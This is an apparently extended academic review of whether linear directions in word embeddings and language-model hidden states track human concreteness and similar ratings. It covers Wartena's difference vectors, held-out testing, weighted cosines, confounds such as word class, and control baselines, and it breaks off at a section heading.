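In *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) systematically varied the choices of vectors and seed words that Grand and colleagues had held fixed. They asked 247 people to rate words for kinds of people, such as *judge*, *thug*, *nurse* and *toddler*, on seventeen dimensions. Three were Osgood's evaluation, potency and activity. The others were age, gender, five racial and ethnic categories, and associations with seven institutions such as medicine and the family. They added three older sets of ratings, then tested how well directions matched the ratings, using a dozen publicly available embeddings, several sets of seed words and several formulas for a word's position.

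The average correlation over all these versions was 0.32. That figure includes many versions that a careful researcher would avoid, such as those using embeddings with only 50 numbers per word. The choice of embedding could lower the correlation by as much as 0.35, but nine of the twelve embeddings gave the highest correlation on at least one dimension. The formula for position hardly mattered. Seed words mattered little except for gender, where using the words printed on the survey's own scale lowered the correlation by about 0.5 compared with seeds such as *he* and *she*. Matching the seeds to the rating scale, as Grand and colleagues did, is therefore not always safe.

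How closely positions matched human ratings depended most on the dimension. The match was good for gender and links to institutions, but poor for age and most of the racial categories. It was better for evaluation and potency than for activity. Joseph and Morgan found a closer match on dimensions where the average survey ratings varied more between words, with a correlation of 0.91 between this spread and how well the dimension matched the ratings. For example, their respondents rated *guy* and *girl* far apart on gender, but gave most of the 56 words analysed similar ratings for how Latino they seemed.

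Simple arithmetic would produce at least part of this pattern. Suppose a word's position equals its true rating plus a random error. If the ratings have variance V and the errors variance E, the expected correlation is

r = √(V / (V + E))

With V = 4 and E = 4, the correlation is 0.71. With V = 1 and the same errors, it is 0.45, even though the direction is just as accurate for each word. The correlation therefore depends on the word list as well as the direction. Joseph and Morgan note that choosing heavily racialised and ungendered words for their own list might have reversed the positions of race and gender. For the same reason, a correlation over 34 animals is not directly comparable with one over thousands of words from the whole dictionary.

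In a separate task, 402 people chose which label was most likely to apply to a person, or to someone seen with that person. The more a dimension counted in these choices, the better the embeddings tended to match human ratings on it (the correlation between the two was 0.86). Plausibly, people write more, and more consistently, about the distinctions they use to sort one another.

For each word and dimension, Joseph and Morgan took the other words that the survey placed clearly above or below it, and counted how many were on the same side in the embedding. The average was 74.9 per cent, which is optimistic because they used the survey to choose the best combination of embedding, seeds and formula for each dimension. Accuracy was nearly perfect for words at the extremes and erratic for those in the middle. On the dimension for how Black a group was perceived to be, it was perfect for *thug*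 and *criminal* but not for *liberal*. The factors they examined, including a word's frequency and number of meanings, explained only about a third of the variation in accuracy.

### Fitted directions and held-out words

A researcher who builds a direction from seed words can test it on every rated word except the seeds, because the ratings did not influence the direction. The researcher loses part of this advantage by trying several embeddings or seed sets and keeping the one that agrees best with the ratings.

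A direction fitted to ratings needs a stricter test. If one assigns ratings at random to n words and runs an ordinary regression on 300 coordinates, the expected fit to those same words is

r² = 300 / (n − 1)

for n above 300. With 1,000 words, r comes to about 0.55 and with 3,000 words to about 0.32, even though there is nothing to find. The fit to the words used for training therefore proves very little, and only words held out of the fitting can show whether the direction has captured the property.

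Holding out words leaves fewer for fitting, so researchers usually cross-validate. They divide the words into, say, five parts, fit on four, predict the fifth, and repeat until each part has been predicted once. Erk and Apidianaki's 0.54 for directions fitted to ratings alone is a cross-validated score.

### Predicting concreteness from word vectors

The concreteness norms of Brysbaert and his co-workers cover nearly 40,000 words and expressions, enough to fit a direction and test it on thousands of other words. Rothe, Ebert and Schütze (2016), in *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation*, did this with word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They trained a rotation of the whole space to push concrete and abstract words apart on a single coordinate and pull words from the same group together on it. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so this coordinate is the projection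 onto one direction in the original space.

Rothe and colleagues learned a concreteness direction from 14,361 words, labelled only as concrete or abstract, and tested it on 8,694 others. Kendall's tau was 0.623, which means that the direction put about 81 per cent of pairs in the right order. *Tree*, *truck* and *kitchen* were at the concrete extreme and *fundamental*, *obvious* and *legitimate* at the abstract one. The same method gave a tau of 0.622 for positive and negative sentiment in English, but only 0.361 for word frequency, even though some of the frequency test words were also in the training set. They suggest that vectors trained to predict contexts contain little information about frequency because a rare word can occur in the same contexts as a common one.

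Others have predicted concreteness ratings more accurately, but without relying on a single direction. Ljubešić, Fišer and Peti-Stantić (2018), in *Predicting Concreteness and Imageability of Words Within and Across Languages*, used fastText vectors and got a rank correlation of 0.887 for 22,797 English words in three-fold cross-validation. With a random 3,000 of those words, they got 0.848. They also aligned the Croatian and English spaces with a linear transformation, trained on 2,682 Croatian words, and predicted the English ratings. This gave a correlation of 0.791, compared with 0.728 from copying the ratings of the English words' Croatian translations. Much of the information about concreteness in the vectors is therefore in corresponding places in the two spaces.

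In *Predicting Word Concreteness and Imagery*, Charbonnier and Wartena predicted concreteness ratings from fastText vectors with a correlation of 0.905 in ten-fold cross-validation, and 0.911 after adding parts of speech and common word endings. Without the vectors, parts of speech and endings such as *-ness* gave a correlation of 0.604. A correlation of 0.6 with concreteness ratings over the whole vocabulary is therefore less impressive than it looks, since it can be reached without any information about a word's contexts.

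Concreteness ratings predicted from word vectors correlated at 0.881 and 0.902 with two older sets of human norms, after every word in those sets was removed from the training data. The large modern norms, collected from people rating the same words, correlate with the two older sets at 0.896 and 0.936, which provides an unusually direct noise ceiling. For these lists, the word vectors predict the old ratings nearly as well as a new group of raters does.

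Charbonnier and Wartena, like Ljubešić and colleagues for their best scores, used a regression that can follow curves. It predicts the rating of a word w as

b + Σ aᵢ · exp(−γ‖w − wᵢ‖²)

where the wᵢ are training words and the exponential shrinks quickly with distance. Each training word mainly affects its own neighbourhood. A held-out *sofa* can get a high rating because *couch* and *armchair* are nearby, whether or not there is any line along which concreteness increases across the whole space. The correlation of 0.911 shows that the vectors contain the information, but the evidence for a line is Rothe and colleagues' lower score. The gap may be small. With the same Google News vectors and nothing else, Charbonnier and Wartena's curved method got a tau of 0.652 against 0.623 for the single direction, though the two teams used different test words.

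Ljubešić and colleagues also fitted a linear version of their regression to see which of the 300 coordinates it used. The 80 largest weights made up half of the total, and the 150 largest made up 80 per cent. If there is a concreteness direction, it combines many coordinates rather than lying along a single one.

### What a good correlation shows about geometry

A good correlation on words that had no part in making the direction shows that positions along it carry information about the ratings. It does not single out one direction. Suppose one has whitened the vectors, so that all coordinates are uncorrelated and equally spread, and let R be the correlation for the best possible direction. A direction at an angle θ to the best one then has the correlation

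r = R · cos θ

If R is 0.9, a direction 30 degrees from the best one scores 0.78, and one 60 degrees away scores 0.45, close to the median for the 52 combinations. Two researchers could each report 0.78 for directions that are 60 degrees apart. Even a score of 0.45 is unlikely to be due to chance, since a random direction in 300 dimensions is nearly at right angles to the best one and would typically score about 0.05. But a direction that mostly measures something else could score 0.45.

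The correlation also does not depend on where the zero point is, because r stays the same when every projection is shifted by the same number or multiplied by the same positive factor. Four words at 1, 2, 3 and 4 along a direction correlate with their concreteness ratings exactly as well as the same words at −3, −1, 1 and 3. In the first case, all four words lie on the same side of the origin, at different distances from it. In the second, the abstract words lie on the opposite side from the concrete ones. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the positions themselves, even for the clear concreteness direction that Wartena found in English and German.

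## Do concrete and abstract words lie at opposite ends of one direction?

A high correlation with concreteness ratings doesn't show whether abstract words share something that makes them the opposite of concrete words or are simply the words that aren't concrete. The ratings can't settle this because the questionnaire gives raters a single scale. To investigate, Wartena used word vectors to locate concrete nouns and abstract nouns separately, then compared the two.

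The study used 300-dimensional fastText vectors, trained on 600 billion tokens of web text for English and on web text and Wikipedia for German. Wartena kept only nouns, for which concreteness is most clearly defined, and used concreteness ratings to select a concrete group and an abstract group. The English ratings came from the norms of Brysbaert and colleagues, and the German ratings from several merged collections.

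| | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 1 to 5 | 1 to 7 |
| All nouns | 18,307 | 3,281 |
| Concrete nouns | 6,345 (rated above 4) | 753 (rated above 6) |
| Abstract nouns | 5,713 (rated below 2.7) | 1,072 (rated below 4) |
| Nouns in between | 6,249 | 1,456 |

### The angle between concreteness and abstractness

Let m be the average vector of all nouns, m_c that of the concrete nouns and m_a that of the abstract nouns. Wartena defined one vector for concreteness and another for abstractness:

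d_c = m_c − m  and  d_a = m_a − m

The cosine between the concreteness and abstractness vectors was −0.945 in English and −0.917 in German, which correspond to angles of 161 and 157 degrees. Wartena considered this perhaps the most remarkable result of the study, because the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions even though they come from separate sets of words. Wartena concluded that concreteness and abstractness are the two extremes of one property.

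Part of this result is arithmetic. Deviations from a common average must cancel out, so

n_c·d_c + n_m·d_m + n_a·d_a = 0

where the n's are the sizes of the groups and d_m is the deviation of the nouns in between. If there were no nouns in between, d_a would be a negative multiple of d_c and the cosine would be exactly −1, even if someone had sorted the nouns by tossing a coin. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026), which looks for a concreteness axis inside language models, uses only nouns rated at least 4 or at most 2. Measured from their joint average, two such groups are always exactly opposite, so a design of this kind cannot test for opposition.

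With a middle group, the cosine can take other values, but chance alone still makes it negative. If one deals N nouns at random into groups of these sizes, the cosine to expect is roughly

−√( n_c·n_a / ((N − n_c)(N − n_a)) )

For three equal groups this gives −0.5, because three deviations of similar size can only cancel if they point about 120 degrees apart. For Wartena's groups it gives −0.49 in English and −0.38 in German. Wartena's paper does not give this baseline, but it follows from the group sizes alone, and the observed cosines should be compared with it rather than with 0. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports a similar problem with the finding that categories such as kinds of animals form simplices (shapes like a triangle or a tetrahedron) in language models. Categories made up of random words form them too.

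The observed cosines are far beyond the baseline, and they also help locate the nouns in between. Wartena gives the lengths of the two vectors as 0.152 (concreteness) and 0.156 (abstractness) in English, and 0.222 and 0.160 in German. Together, the cosines, these lengths and the group sizes determine the positions of all three group averages. In English, the concrete and abstract averages are 0.30 apart, and the average of the nouns in between is about halfway between them, 0.075 off the line that joins them. In German, the concrete and abstract averages are 0.37 apart, and the middle average is a little over halfway from the concrete end and 0.085 off the line. The averages of three random groups of equal size would form a roughly equilateral triangle, whose height is 87 per cent of its base. Here the height is about a quarter of the base, so nouns with middling ratings lie, on average,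 fairly close to the line between concrete and abstract nouns, though not on it.

The lengths of the vectors matter as much as the cosines. Suppose abstractness were only the absence of concreteness, so that abstract nouns did not differ on average from the nouns in between. Both groups would then have the same average, which would have to balance that of the concrete nouns, so the cosine would be close to −1 on this view too. But the abstractness vector would be short, with a length of 0.08 in English (6,345/11,962 of the length of the concreteness vector) and 0.07 in German. The actual lengths are about twice that, so the abstract nouns do lie further from the concrete nouns than the middle ones do, which supports Wartena's conclusion more strongly than the cosines alone could.

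### How far the constructions agree

Wartena also compared four ways of computing a single direction. The simplest subtracts the abstractness vector from the concreteness vector after scaling both to length 1, which gives a direction within about two degrees of the plain difference of means between the two groups. Another takes the first principal component of the concrete and abstract nouns pooled together. The other two are regressions that predict the ratings of all nouns from their word vectors, each scaled to length 1. One minimises squared errors, and the other uses the Huber loss with a threshold of 0.25 plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights.

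| Direction | Cosine with difference vector, English | Correlation with ratings, English | Cosine with difference vector, German | Correlation with ratings, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete minus abstract | 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.80 |
| First principal component | 0.912 | 0.78 | 0.932 | 0.74 |
| Huber regression with penalty | 0.971 | 0.86 | 0.988 | 0.80 |
| Least-squares regression | 0.618 | 0.89 | 0.591 | 0.84 |

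The correlations here measure each word's position by its cosine with the direction. Using projections instead lowers them for every direction in both languages, and the difference vector's correlation drops from 0.85 to 0.74 in English. Wartena concludes that only the direction of a word vector matters for concreteness, not its length. For the two regressions, some of the cosine's advantage comes from fitting them to vectors of length 1.

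Some of the agreement between directions also follows from how they are defined. In English, the concreteness vector has a cosine of 0.986 with the combined difference vector, but this follows from the cosine of −0.945 between the concreteness and abstractness vectors, since √((1 + 0.945)/2) = 0.986. The principal component is better evidence because its formula doesn't use the ratings. In English it lies only 24 degrees from the difference vector, so concreteness is close to the largest source of variation among these nouns. However, the choice of nouns favours this result, because Wartena left out those in the middle of the scale.

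The least-squares vector is the exception, since it fits the ratings best but is about 52 degrees from the difference vector in English and 54 degrees in German. Wartena writes in the abstract that the various methods are "always resulting in roughly the same vector", which the tables contradict. Wartena acknowledges the exception in the body of the paper and attributes it to extreme values, which strongly influence squared errors.

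The penalty on large weights is a likelier explanation than the Huber loss's resistance to outliers for why the Huber vector stayed close to the difference vector. Ratings between 1 and 5 cannot produce very large outliers. Least squares turns away from the difference of means even on clean data, because it corrects for correlations among the coordinates, and regression with the Huber loss makes the same kind of correction. Wartena did not vary the loss and the penalty separately, so the paper's results cannot show which one was responsible.

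Researchers who analyse brain recordings have the same difficulty with regression weights. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two sensors and two experimental conditions. Only the first sensor's average differs between the conditions, and its readings correlate with the condition at 0.83. The best linear combination raises the correlation to 0.92 by giving the second sensor twice as much weight as the first, although the second sensor only helps cancel noise that the two share. The best weights point 63 degrees away from the difference between the two conditions' averages.

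Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 sensors with a known signal pattern. The weights of an unpenalised logistic regression correlated with that pattern at only 0.44. Penalising the weights raised the correlation to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the type of penalty. Multiplying the weights by C, the sensors' covariance matrix, raised it to at least 0.96. This works because least-squares regression multiplies the difference of means by C⁻¹, and multiplying by C undoes that. Anyone who knows C can therefore convert between the weights and the difference of means.

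### What the 52 degrees mean

The angle between these two vectors depends on the scale of the coordinates. In the invented example with the swapped coordinates of *chair* and *apple*, the difference of means was (4, 0) and the regression weights were (1, −1), 45 degrees apart. Multiplying every word's second coordinate by 10 leaves the difference of means at (4, 0), because the groups do not differ on that coordinate. The weights become (1, −0.1), which give the same predicted ratings, and the angle shrinks to 6 degrees. Halving the second coordinate instead makes the weights (1, −2) and the angle 63 degrees.

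Yao, Li and Liu (2026) state in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that when an invertible matrix A changes the coordinates, a difference between vectors changes from v to Av, while probe weights must change from w to A⁻ᵀw (the inverse of A, transposed) to keep their predictions. The two are therefore different kinds of object, although both are lists of 300 numbers. Comparing them by cosine assumes that the space's lengths and angles are meaningful, which word2vec's prediction formula does not guarantee. Replacing every word vector x by Ax and the weight table M by MA⁻¹ leaves all the model's predictions unchanged. In practice, cosines between trained word vectors do reflect similarity of meaning, so researchers are right to use them. But the angle between regression weights and a difference of means is weak evidence of whether the two score words differently.

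A better comparison weights the cosine by the covariance of the data. For two directions u and v it is

(u · Cv) / ( √(u · Cu) · √(v · Cv) )

The weighted cosine of u and v is the correlation between the positions they give to the same words. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested it on probes trained on the hidden states of three language models. They trained probes on 24 datasets covering truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, and measured how well the similarity between two probes predicted the first probe's success on the second probe's dataset. The weighted cosine explained at least 93 per cent of the variation in success under every condition they tried, while the plain cosine explained between 6 and 72 per cent.

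Wartena did not report weighted cosines, but one can calculate them here from the published correlations, because the weighted cosine between any direction and the least-squares one equals the ratio of their correlations with the ratings. For the difference vector this gives 0.85/0.89, or 0.96, in English and 0.80/0.84, or 0.95, in German. These figures are approximate if Wartena's correlations include words other than the nouns used for the regression. By this measure the angle is about 17 degrees rather than 52, so the two vectors put the nouns in nearly the same order even though they point in quite different directions.

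Several directions order words by concreteness about equally well, so any of them can safely be called "the" concreteness direction when the purpose is to order words. For moving a word's vector towards the concrete end, the difference vector is the natural choice, because a step along the regression weights also changes coordinates that are unrelated to concreteness and that the regression uses only to cancel noise.

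The small advantage of least squares in the correlations also needs a correction. Wartena did not set aside any words for testing and warns against reading the numbers as predictions. When a regression fits 300 weights to n words, the share of variation that it leaves unexplained is larger on new words, by a factor of roughly

(n / (n − 300))²

Correcting for overfitting multiplies the unexplained share of variance by 1.03 for the 18,307 English nouns, so the least-squares correlation of 0.89 hardly changes. For the 3,281 German nouns the factor is 1.21, which raises the unexplained share from 29 to 36 per cent and lowers the correlation from 0.84 to about 0.80. The difference vector scores the same in German, and it has much less scope for overfitting because it is computed only from averages. Least squares therefore probably keeps a real but small advantage in English and perhaps none in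 German. The study by Rothe and colleagues shows that a single direction also works on new words. Its tau of 0.623 on held-out English words is close to the 0.65 that Wartena's difference vector gets without a held-out test.

### Are abstract words more scattered?

Earlier studies had found that abstract words occur in more diverse contexts than concrete ones. If that made abstract words less similar to one another, their vectors might point in many directions, and "abstract" would not describe one end of a single direction well. Wartena tested this by drawing 100 concrete and 100 abstract nouns at random and averaging the cosines between all pairs.

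| Average cosine between pairs | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Within the concrete nouns | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Within the abstract nouns | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| All 200 nouns together | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The abstract nouns were, if anything, slightly more similar to one another, and Wartena took this as further evidence that the two ends are symmetric. A gap of 0.01 or 0.02 from a single random draw is too small to suggest a difference either way. The bottom row of the table includes the pairs within each group. Without them, the average similarity between a concrete and an abstract noun is about 0.08 in English and 0.14 in German, so the two groups are further apart than they appear in the table.

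These averages also show that only a small part of a noun's position depends on concreteness. If all vectors have length 1, the average cosine within a group estimates the squared length of the group's average vector. Subtracting it from 1 gives the average squared distance between a word and that average vector. In English, this squared distance is 0.87 for concrete nouns and 0.85 for abstract ones, so a typical noun is about 0.93 from the centre of its own group, while the two centres are only about 0.3 apart. A single direction can still separate the groups because the scatter is spread over 300 dimensions. If the scatter were equal in every dimension, it would typically be 0.93/√300, or about 0.05, along each one.

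Two groups of words can have the same average cosine over all pairs and still differ in diversity, for example if one forms several tight clusters and the other is spread evenly over the same region. *Uncovering Visual-Semantic Psycholinguistic Properties from the Distributional Structure of Text Embedding Space* (2025) finds that, in a large collection of text embeddings, words that are hard to picture, such as *thing*, have wider and more overlapping neighbourhoods than words like *beach*. The two results are compatible because a word can occur in very varied contexts without being far from other abstract words, and a static embedding reduces all those contexts to a single point.

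### Adding concreteness to a word

Wartena's last test was whether moving a word's vector along the direction makes the word more concrete. Many words have one sense that is more concrete than another. *School* can mean an institution or a building, and its static vector blends both senses with a school of fish, a school of painters and the verb. If the senses differed mainly in concreteness, adding some of the direction to the vector should bring it closer to *schoolhouse*, and subtracting some should bring it closer to abstract words about education.

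Wartena scaled the difference vector to length 1 and used 0.2 times this vector as the step, because the most concrete and most abstract words project roughly 0.2 along it. In a two-dimensional picture of the space, the step moved words like *school* and *hospital* towards related concrete or abstract words, as hoped. Wartena also chose ten ambiguous words in each language, paired each with one word related to its concrete sense and one related to its abstract sense, and measured the change in cosine after the corresponding step. These results were less encouraging.

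| Word | Concrete relative | Cosine before | Change | Abstract relative | Cosine before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *passage* | *passageway* | 0.52 | +0.05 | *transition* | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| *replacement* | *successor* | 0.38 | −0.07 | *replacing* | 0.60 | −0.04 |
| *opening* | *gap* | 0.36 | −0.02 | *initiative* | 0.24 | +0.02 |
| *Schule* (school) | *Schulgebäude* (school building) | 0.64 | +0.02 | *Lernen* (learning) | 0.45 | +0.01 |
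| *Parlament* (parliament) | *Parlamentsgebäude* (parliament building) | 0.70 | +0.01 | *Politik* (politics) | 0.47 | +0.01 |
| *Fabrik* (factory) | *Schornstein* (chimney) | 0.31 | +0.07 | *Produktion* (production) | 0.57 | +0.01 |

For the ten English words, the step towards the concrete sense raised the cosine by less than 0.01 on average, and the step towards the abstract sense lowered it by about 0.01. Only *opening* moved closer to its abstract relative. The results were somewhat better for German, where the two steps raised the cosine by 0.03 and 0.01 on average. The languages are hard to compare, though, because the German words are ambiguous between a building or place and an institution, while most of the English words are ambiguous between a process and a person or thing involved in it.

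The step was too small to produce large changes, whatever its direction. Suppose all vectors have length 1, the ambiguous word sits at 0 on the concreteness direction, and its concrete relative sits at 0.2. If the pair starts with a cosine of 0.64, like *Schule* and *Schulgebäude*, the cosine can rise by only about 0.03. The average German gain for concrete senses is close to that, so the direction seems to work about as well as it could for them. A few words, such as *Fabrik*, gained more, which can happen if a word's vector is shorter than 1.

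The starting cosines are stronger evidence than the changes. Two vectors of length 1 that differed only by a step of 0.2 along the direction would have a cosine of 0.98. *Parlament* and *Parlamentsgebäude*, which Wartena regards as a real synonym for the building sense, have a cosine of 0.70. A step of 0.2 accounts for only 0.04 of their squared distance of 0.60, so nearly all of the difference between the two vectors lies in other directions.

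Wartena likewise interprets the results as showing that the senses clearly differ in concreteness but also in much else, so simply adding concreteness does not turn one into the other. Wartena also admits that the test is hard to evaluate, because nobody knows what the vector of a single sense should be, and a related word is only a stand-in for it. According to Wartena, it might still be possible to learn a regular relation between the vectors of such senses, if that relation is more complex than a step in one fixed direction.

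## Could the direction be tracking something other than the psychological dimension?

A direction may order words by concreteness because it tracks concreteness, or because it tracks a confound, meaning another property that concrete words tend to share. Other dimensions have confounds too (dominance ratings, for instance, largely follow valence), but concreteness has a great many.

### Properties that vary with concreteness

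Part of speech is the best documented alternative. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* reports that nouns average 3.52, verbs 2.92 and adjectives 2.49 in the concreteness norms of Brysbaert and colleagues. Nouns and adjectives occur in different positions in a sentence, so they have different neighbouring words and therefore different vectors. A direction running from adjectives to nouns would order words roughly by concreteness even if it carried no information about what people can see or touch. The direction found by Rothe and colleagues may reflect this difference, since the concrete words at one extreme, such as *truck*, are nouns and the abstract words at the other, such as *obvious*, are adjectives.

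In *The linguistic dimensions of concrete and abstract concepts*, Strik Lievers, Bolognesi and Winter (2021) sorted about 19,000 English words into nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and function words such as prepositions. Word class alone accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in concreteness ratings, so a direction that detected only word class could reach a correlation of about 0.5 with the ratings over a mixed vocabulary.

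Restricting a study to nouns, as Wartena did, removes this difference but leaves others. Strik Lievers and her co-workers compared count nouns, such as *cat*, with mass nouns, such as *sand*. The 3,599 count nouns averaged 3.78 and the 801 mass nouns 2.76, a gap about as large as the one between nouns and adjectives. Count nouns follow *a* and take a plural, while mass nouns follow *much*, and a program that learns from neighbouring words has access to these cues. Countability accounted for 16 per cent of the variation among the nouns, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.4.

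A word's spelling also helps predict its rating. Each additional morpheme (a meaningful part of a word, such as *un-* or *-ness*) lowered the average rating by 0.53 points. Words ending in *-ly* averaged 2.11, while words ending in *-er*, such as *worker*, averaged 3.91. In its standard form, fastText builds a word's vector partly from vectors for fragments of its spelling, so endings can affect the vector directly. Word class, countability, the number of morphemes, the number of sounds and the language a word came from together accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in ratings.

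Some of this may come from the raters. Strik Lievers and colleagues point out that people rating a long list of words may take shortcuts, such as giving a word a lower rating because it is a verb. In that case the norms would mix grammar with perceptibility, and so would a direction that fits them perfectly.

If the rated vocabulary contained many rare names for objects and many common abstract words, a direction from common to rare words would look like a concreteness direction. Rothe and colleagues found a frequency direction that agreed weakly with actual word frequencies, so the vectors do contain some information about frequency.

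It is harder to rule out that a concreteness direction is tracking topic. Concrete words are common in writing about cooking and furniture, abstract ones in writing about law and politics, and a word's neighbours depend heavily on the subject of the text. A direction that only separated recipes from parliamentary reports would still rank *onion* as more concrete than *sovereignty*. It would fail to separate *gavel* from *justice*, which occur in the same sort of text.

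It is hard to predict how a word's number of senses relates to its concreteness. Metaphor tends to give concrete words abstract senses, as when *support* comes to mean approval, so words with many senses might be more abstract than average. But metaphors usually start from concrete words, so they might also be more concrete than average. Other new senses are themselves concrete, as when *dish* means both the food and the container. Strik Lievers and her colleagues left the number of senses out of their analysis for these reasons, and because nobody knows which sense the raters had in mind.

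The remaining alternatives are closer in meaning to concreteness. Imageability is how readily a word brings a picture to mind. Its ratings closely follow concreteness ratings, although people can picture a *ghost* without ever having seen one. A direction that tracked specificity would place *hammer* above *thing*, as a concreteness direction should, but it would also place *subjunctive*, an abstract word, near *hammer*. A direction that tracked emotional content could separate *hope* (mean concreteness rating 1.19) from *carrot* (5), but it would misplace *afterthought*, which is abstract and hardly emotional.

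### How well a rival would have to fit

A simple bound eliminates many of these rivals as complete explanations. Let p be a word's position along the direction, y its rating and f its value on the rival property. If the direction agrees with the ratings only because both are related to f, and the relations are straight-line ones, then

r(p, y) = r(p, f) · r(f, y)

No correlation is larger than 1, so the direction's correlation with the ratings, r(p, y), cannot be larger than the rival's, r(f, y).

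Wartena's difference vector has a correlation of 0.85 with the ratings of English nouns. All the grammatical and formal properties together explain 46 per cent of the variance in ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.68. Giving less weight to words on which raters disagreed raises these figures to 56 per cent and 0.75, which is still too low to account for the vector's correlation. The figures for grammatical and formal properties come from a mixed vocabulary, and those for nouns alone could differ somewhat.

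The same reasoning applies to the direction of Rothe and colleagues, which ordered 81 per cent of word pairs correctly. If ratings are roughly normally distributed within each part of speech, the averages, spreads and numbers of nouns, verbs and adjectives in the norms imply that sorting by part of speech alone would order about 63 per cent of pairs correctly. Part of speech might have contributed to the result, but it cannot explain all of it.

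Imageability passes this test because its ratings are so close to those for concreteness. Topic passes because it isn't a single number, and a well-chosen mixture of many topics might predict concreteness very accurately. A property that fails the test can still affect a direction. For example, a direction might measure concreteness well but also lean towards count nouns, which would matter to anyone who used it to change a model's output. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* acknowledges that its axis may encode other correlated factors, and that moving along it may change more than concreteness.

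### Controls for rival properties

The easiest control is a baseline that ranks the words by frequency alone, to see how well that ranking matches the ratings. Erk and Apidianaki included such a baseline for complexity, and Charbonnier and Wartena's test of parts of speech and word endings served the same purpose for concreteness. If a direction beats the baseline, the vectors add some information, but the direction may still partly track the baseline property.

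Fitting and testing a direction within one word class removes differences between classes, provided each word's class is known, but the class can be unclear. Raters saw *leak* without a sentence, for example, and in film subtitles it is a noun 81 per cent of the time and a verb otherwise. *Investigating the Nature of Disagreements on Mid-Scale Ratings* (2023) selects words more strictly, dropping those whose main class covers less than 95 per cent of their occurrences, those that two text collections classify differently, and those that occur fewer than 10,000 times. This leaves 5,448 nouns, 1,280 verbs and 2,205 adjectives out of about 40,000 words.

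Ratings vary less among adjectives (a standard deviation of 0.51) than among nouns (1.01). If a word's position along the direction equals its true rating plus random error, a direction that scores 0.86 on nouns would score only about 0.65 on adjectives with errors of the same size. A lower score on adjectives therefore does not prove that the direction works only for nouns.

Partial correlation estimates how closely positions and ratings agree once one has subtracted what a rival property predicts about each:

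r(p, y given f) = [r(p, y) − r(p, f) · r(f, y)] / √[(1 − r(p, f)²)(1 − r(f, y)²)]

Partial correlation estimates how much of a direction's correlation with the ratings remains after controlling for a rival variable. Suppose the direction correlates at 0.5 with the ratings. If the rival correlates at 0.8 with the direction and 0.6 with the ratings, the partial correlation is 0.04. If the rival's correlations are 0.3 and 0.2 instead, the partial correlation is 0.47. The method removes only linear relations, and it removes too little if the rival is measured noisily, as counts of a word's senses are bound to be. Controlling for imageability can remove too much, because it also removes most of the variation in concreteness. A small partial correlation would then be weak evidence that the direction is invalid.

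### Controls for chance and for the shape of the space

Other controls test whether any direction, or any set of ratings, would have given a similar result. Researchers can draw a thousand random directions and count how many match the ratings as well as the proposed one. If the vectors have equal variance in every direction, random directions correlate with the ratings at close to zero. Real embeddings often have much more variance in some directions than in others, which can make these correlations larger. Suppose that one of 300 components holds 90 per cent of the variance and correlates at 0.5 with the ratings, while the rest of the variance is evenly spread and unrelated to them. A random direction would then typically correlate with the ratings at about 0.45 in absolute value, because most of the variation in its projections comes from that one component.

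Random baselines are just as useful for judging the effects of damaging a model. In the conference poster *Do LLMs Encode Human-Aligned Representations of Semantic Concreteness?*, Yao, Duan and colleagues (2026) switched off the units that contributed most to predicting concreteness in two language models, then compared the models' own concreteness ratings with human ones. For Gemma2-9B-IT, the correlation fell from 0.472 to 0.189, but only to 0.423 when they switched off random units. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 0.740 to 0.660, and switching off random units produced more than half of that drop, lowering it to 0.695.

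Lopsidedness also motivates removing the dominant components that all the word vectors share. One subtracts the average vector m, finds the few components v₁ … v_D with the largest variance over the whole vocabulary, and subtracts each word's projections on them:

w′ = (w − m) − Σ [(w − m) · vᵢ] vᵢ

One control is to subtract the mean vector m, remove the dominant components, and compute the direction again. Subtracting m alone changes cosines but not the correlation of projections with ratings. A direction that still works after the full procedure does not depend on the few features that dominate the whole space. Failure is harder to interpret for concreteness, because the largest component among Wartena's concrete and abstract nouns lay only 24 degrees from the difference vector. Removing dominant components could therefore remove concreteness itself.

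Comparing the concreteness direction with a rival's direction is of limited use in 300 dimensions, where two unrelated directions are nearly always close to a right angle. In *Signal in Noise*, Chu, Srinivasa Desikan and colleagues (2022) made the comparison in two dimensions, where a near-right angle is less likely to arise by chance. They fed 40,000 English words, 40,000 random letter strings and 20,000 invented words to CharacterBERT, a model that reads words letter by letter, and found an axis from random strings to real words. Concreteness varied along a direction at 86.6 degrees to this axis. Two random lines in a plane would come that close to a right angle only about 4 per cent of the time. However, the researchers reduced the 512-dimensional space to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that distorts distances, so the angle may not exist in the original space. They also mixed word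 classes, and adverbs, the most abstract class, lay closer to the real-word end than nouns did.

Shuffling the ratings among the words tests the fitting procedure. A direction fitted to the shuffled ratings should score about zero on held-out words. If it scores higher, information has leaked from the test words into the fitting. But shuffling also breaks every link between the ratings and frequency, part of speech or topic, so a direction that tracks only frequency will easily pass this control.

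Hidden states in language models raise a further problem. The same word can appear in many sentences, so a probe may learn to identify the word and reproduce its rating. Hewitt and Liang addressed this in 2019 with control tasks. They gave each word a random label, kept it the same wherever the word occurred, and trained probes on both the random labels and the real ones. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Low selectivity means that the probe could have succeeded by memorising words.

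*Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* asked four language models how concrete a noun was, and trained a small neural network to predict the human rating from the last hidden state. When the noun was given without a sentence for context, the predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.98 in every model, higher than the 0.92 correlation between the modern ratings and the older British ones. If the same noun appeared in both the training and test examples, the network could have memorized its rating. A control task would show whether it did. Static embeddings don't have this problem because each word has only one vector, so a held-out word never appears in training.

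### Removing concreteness from the vectors

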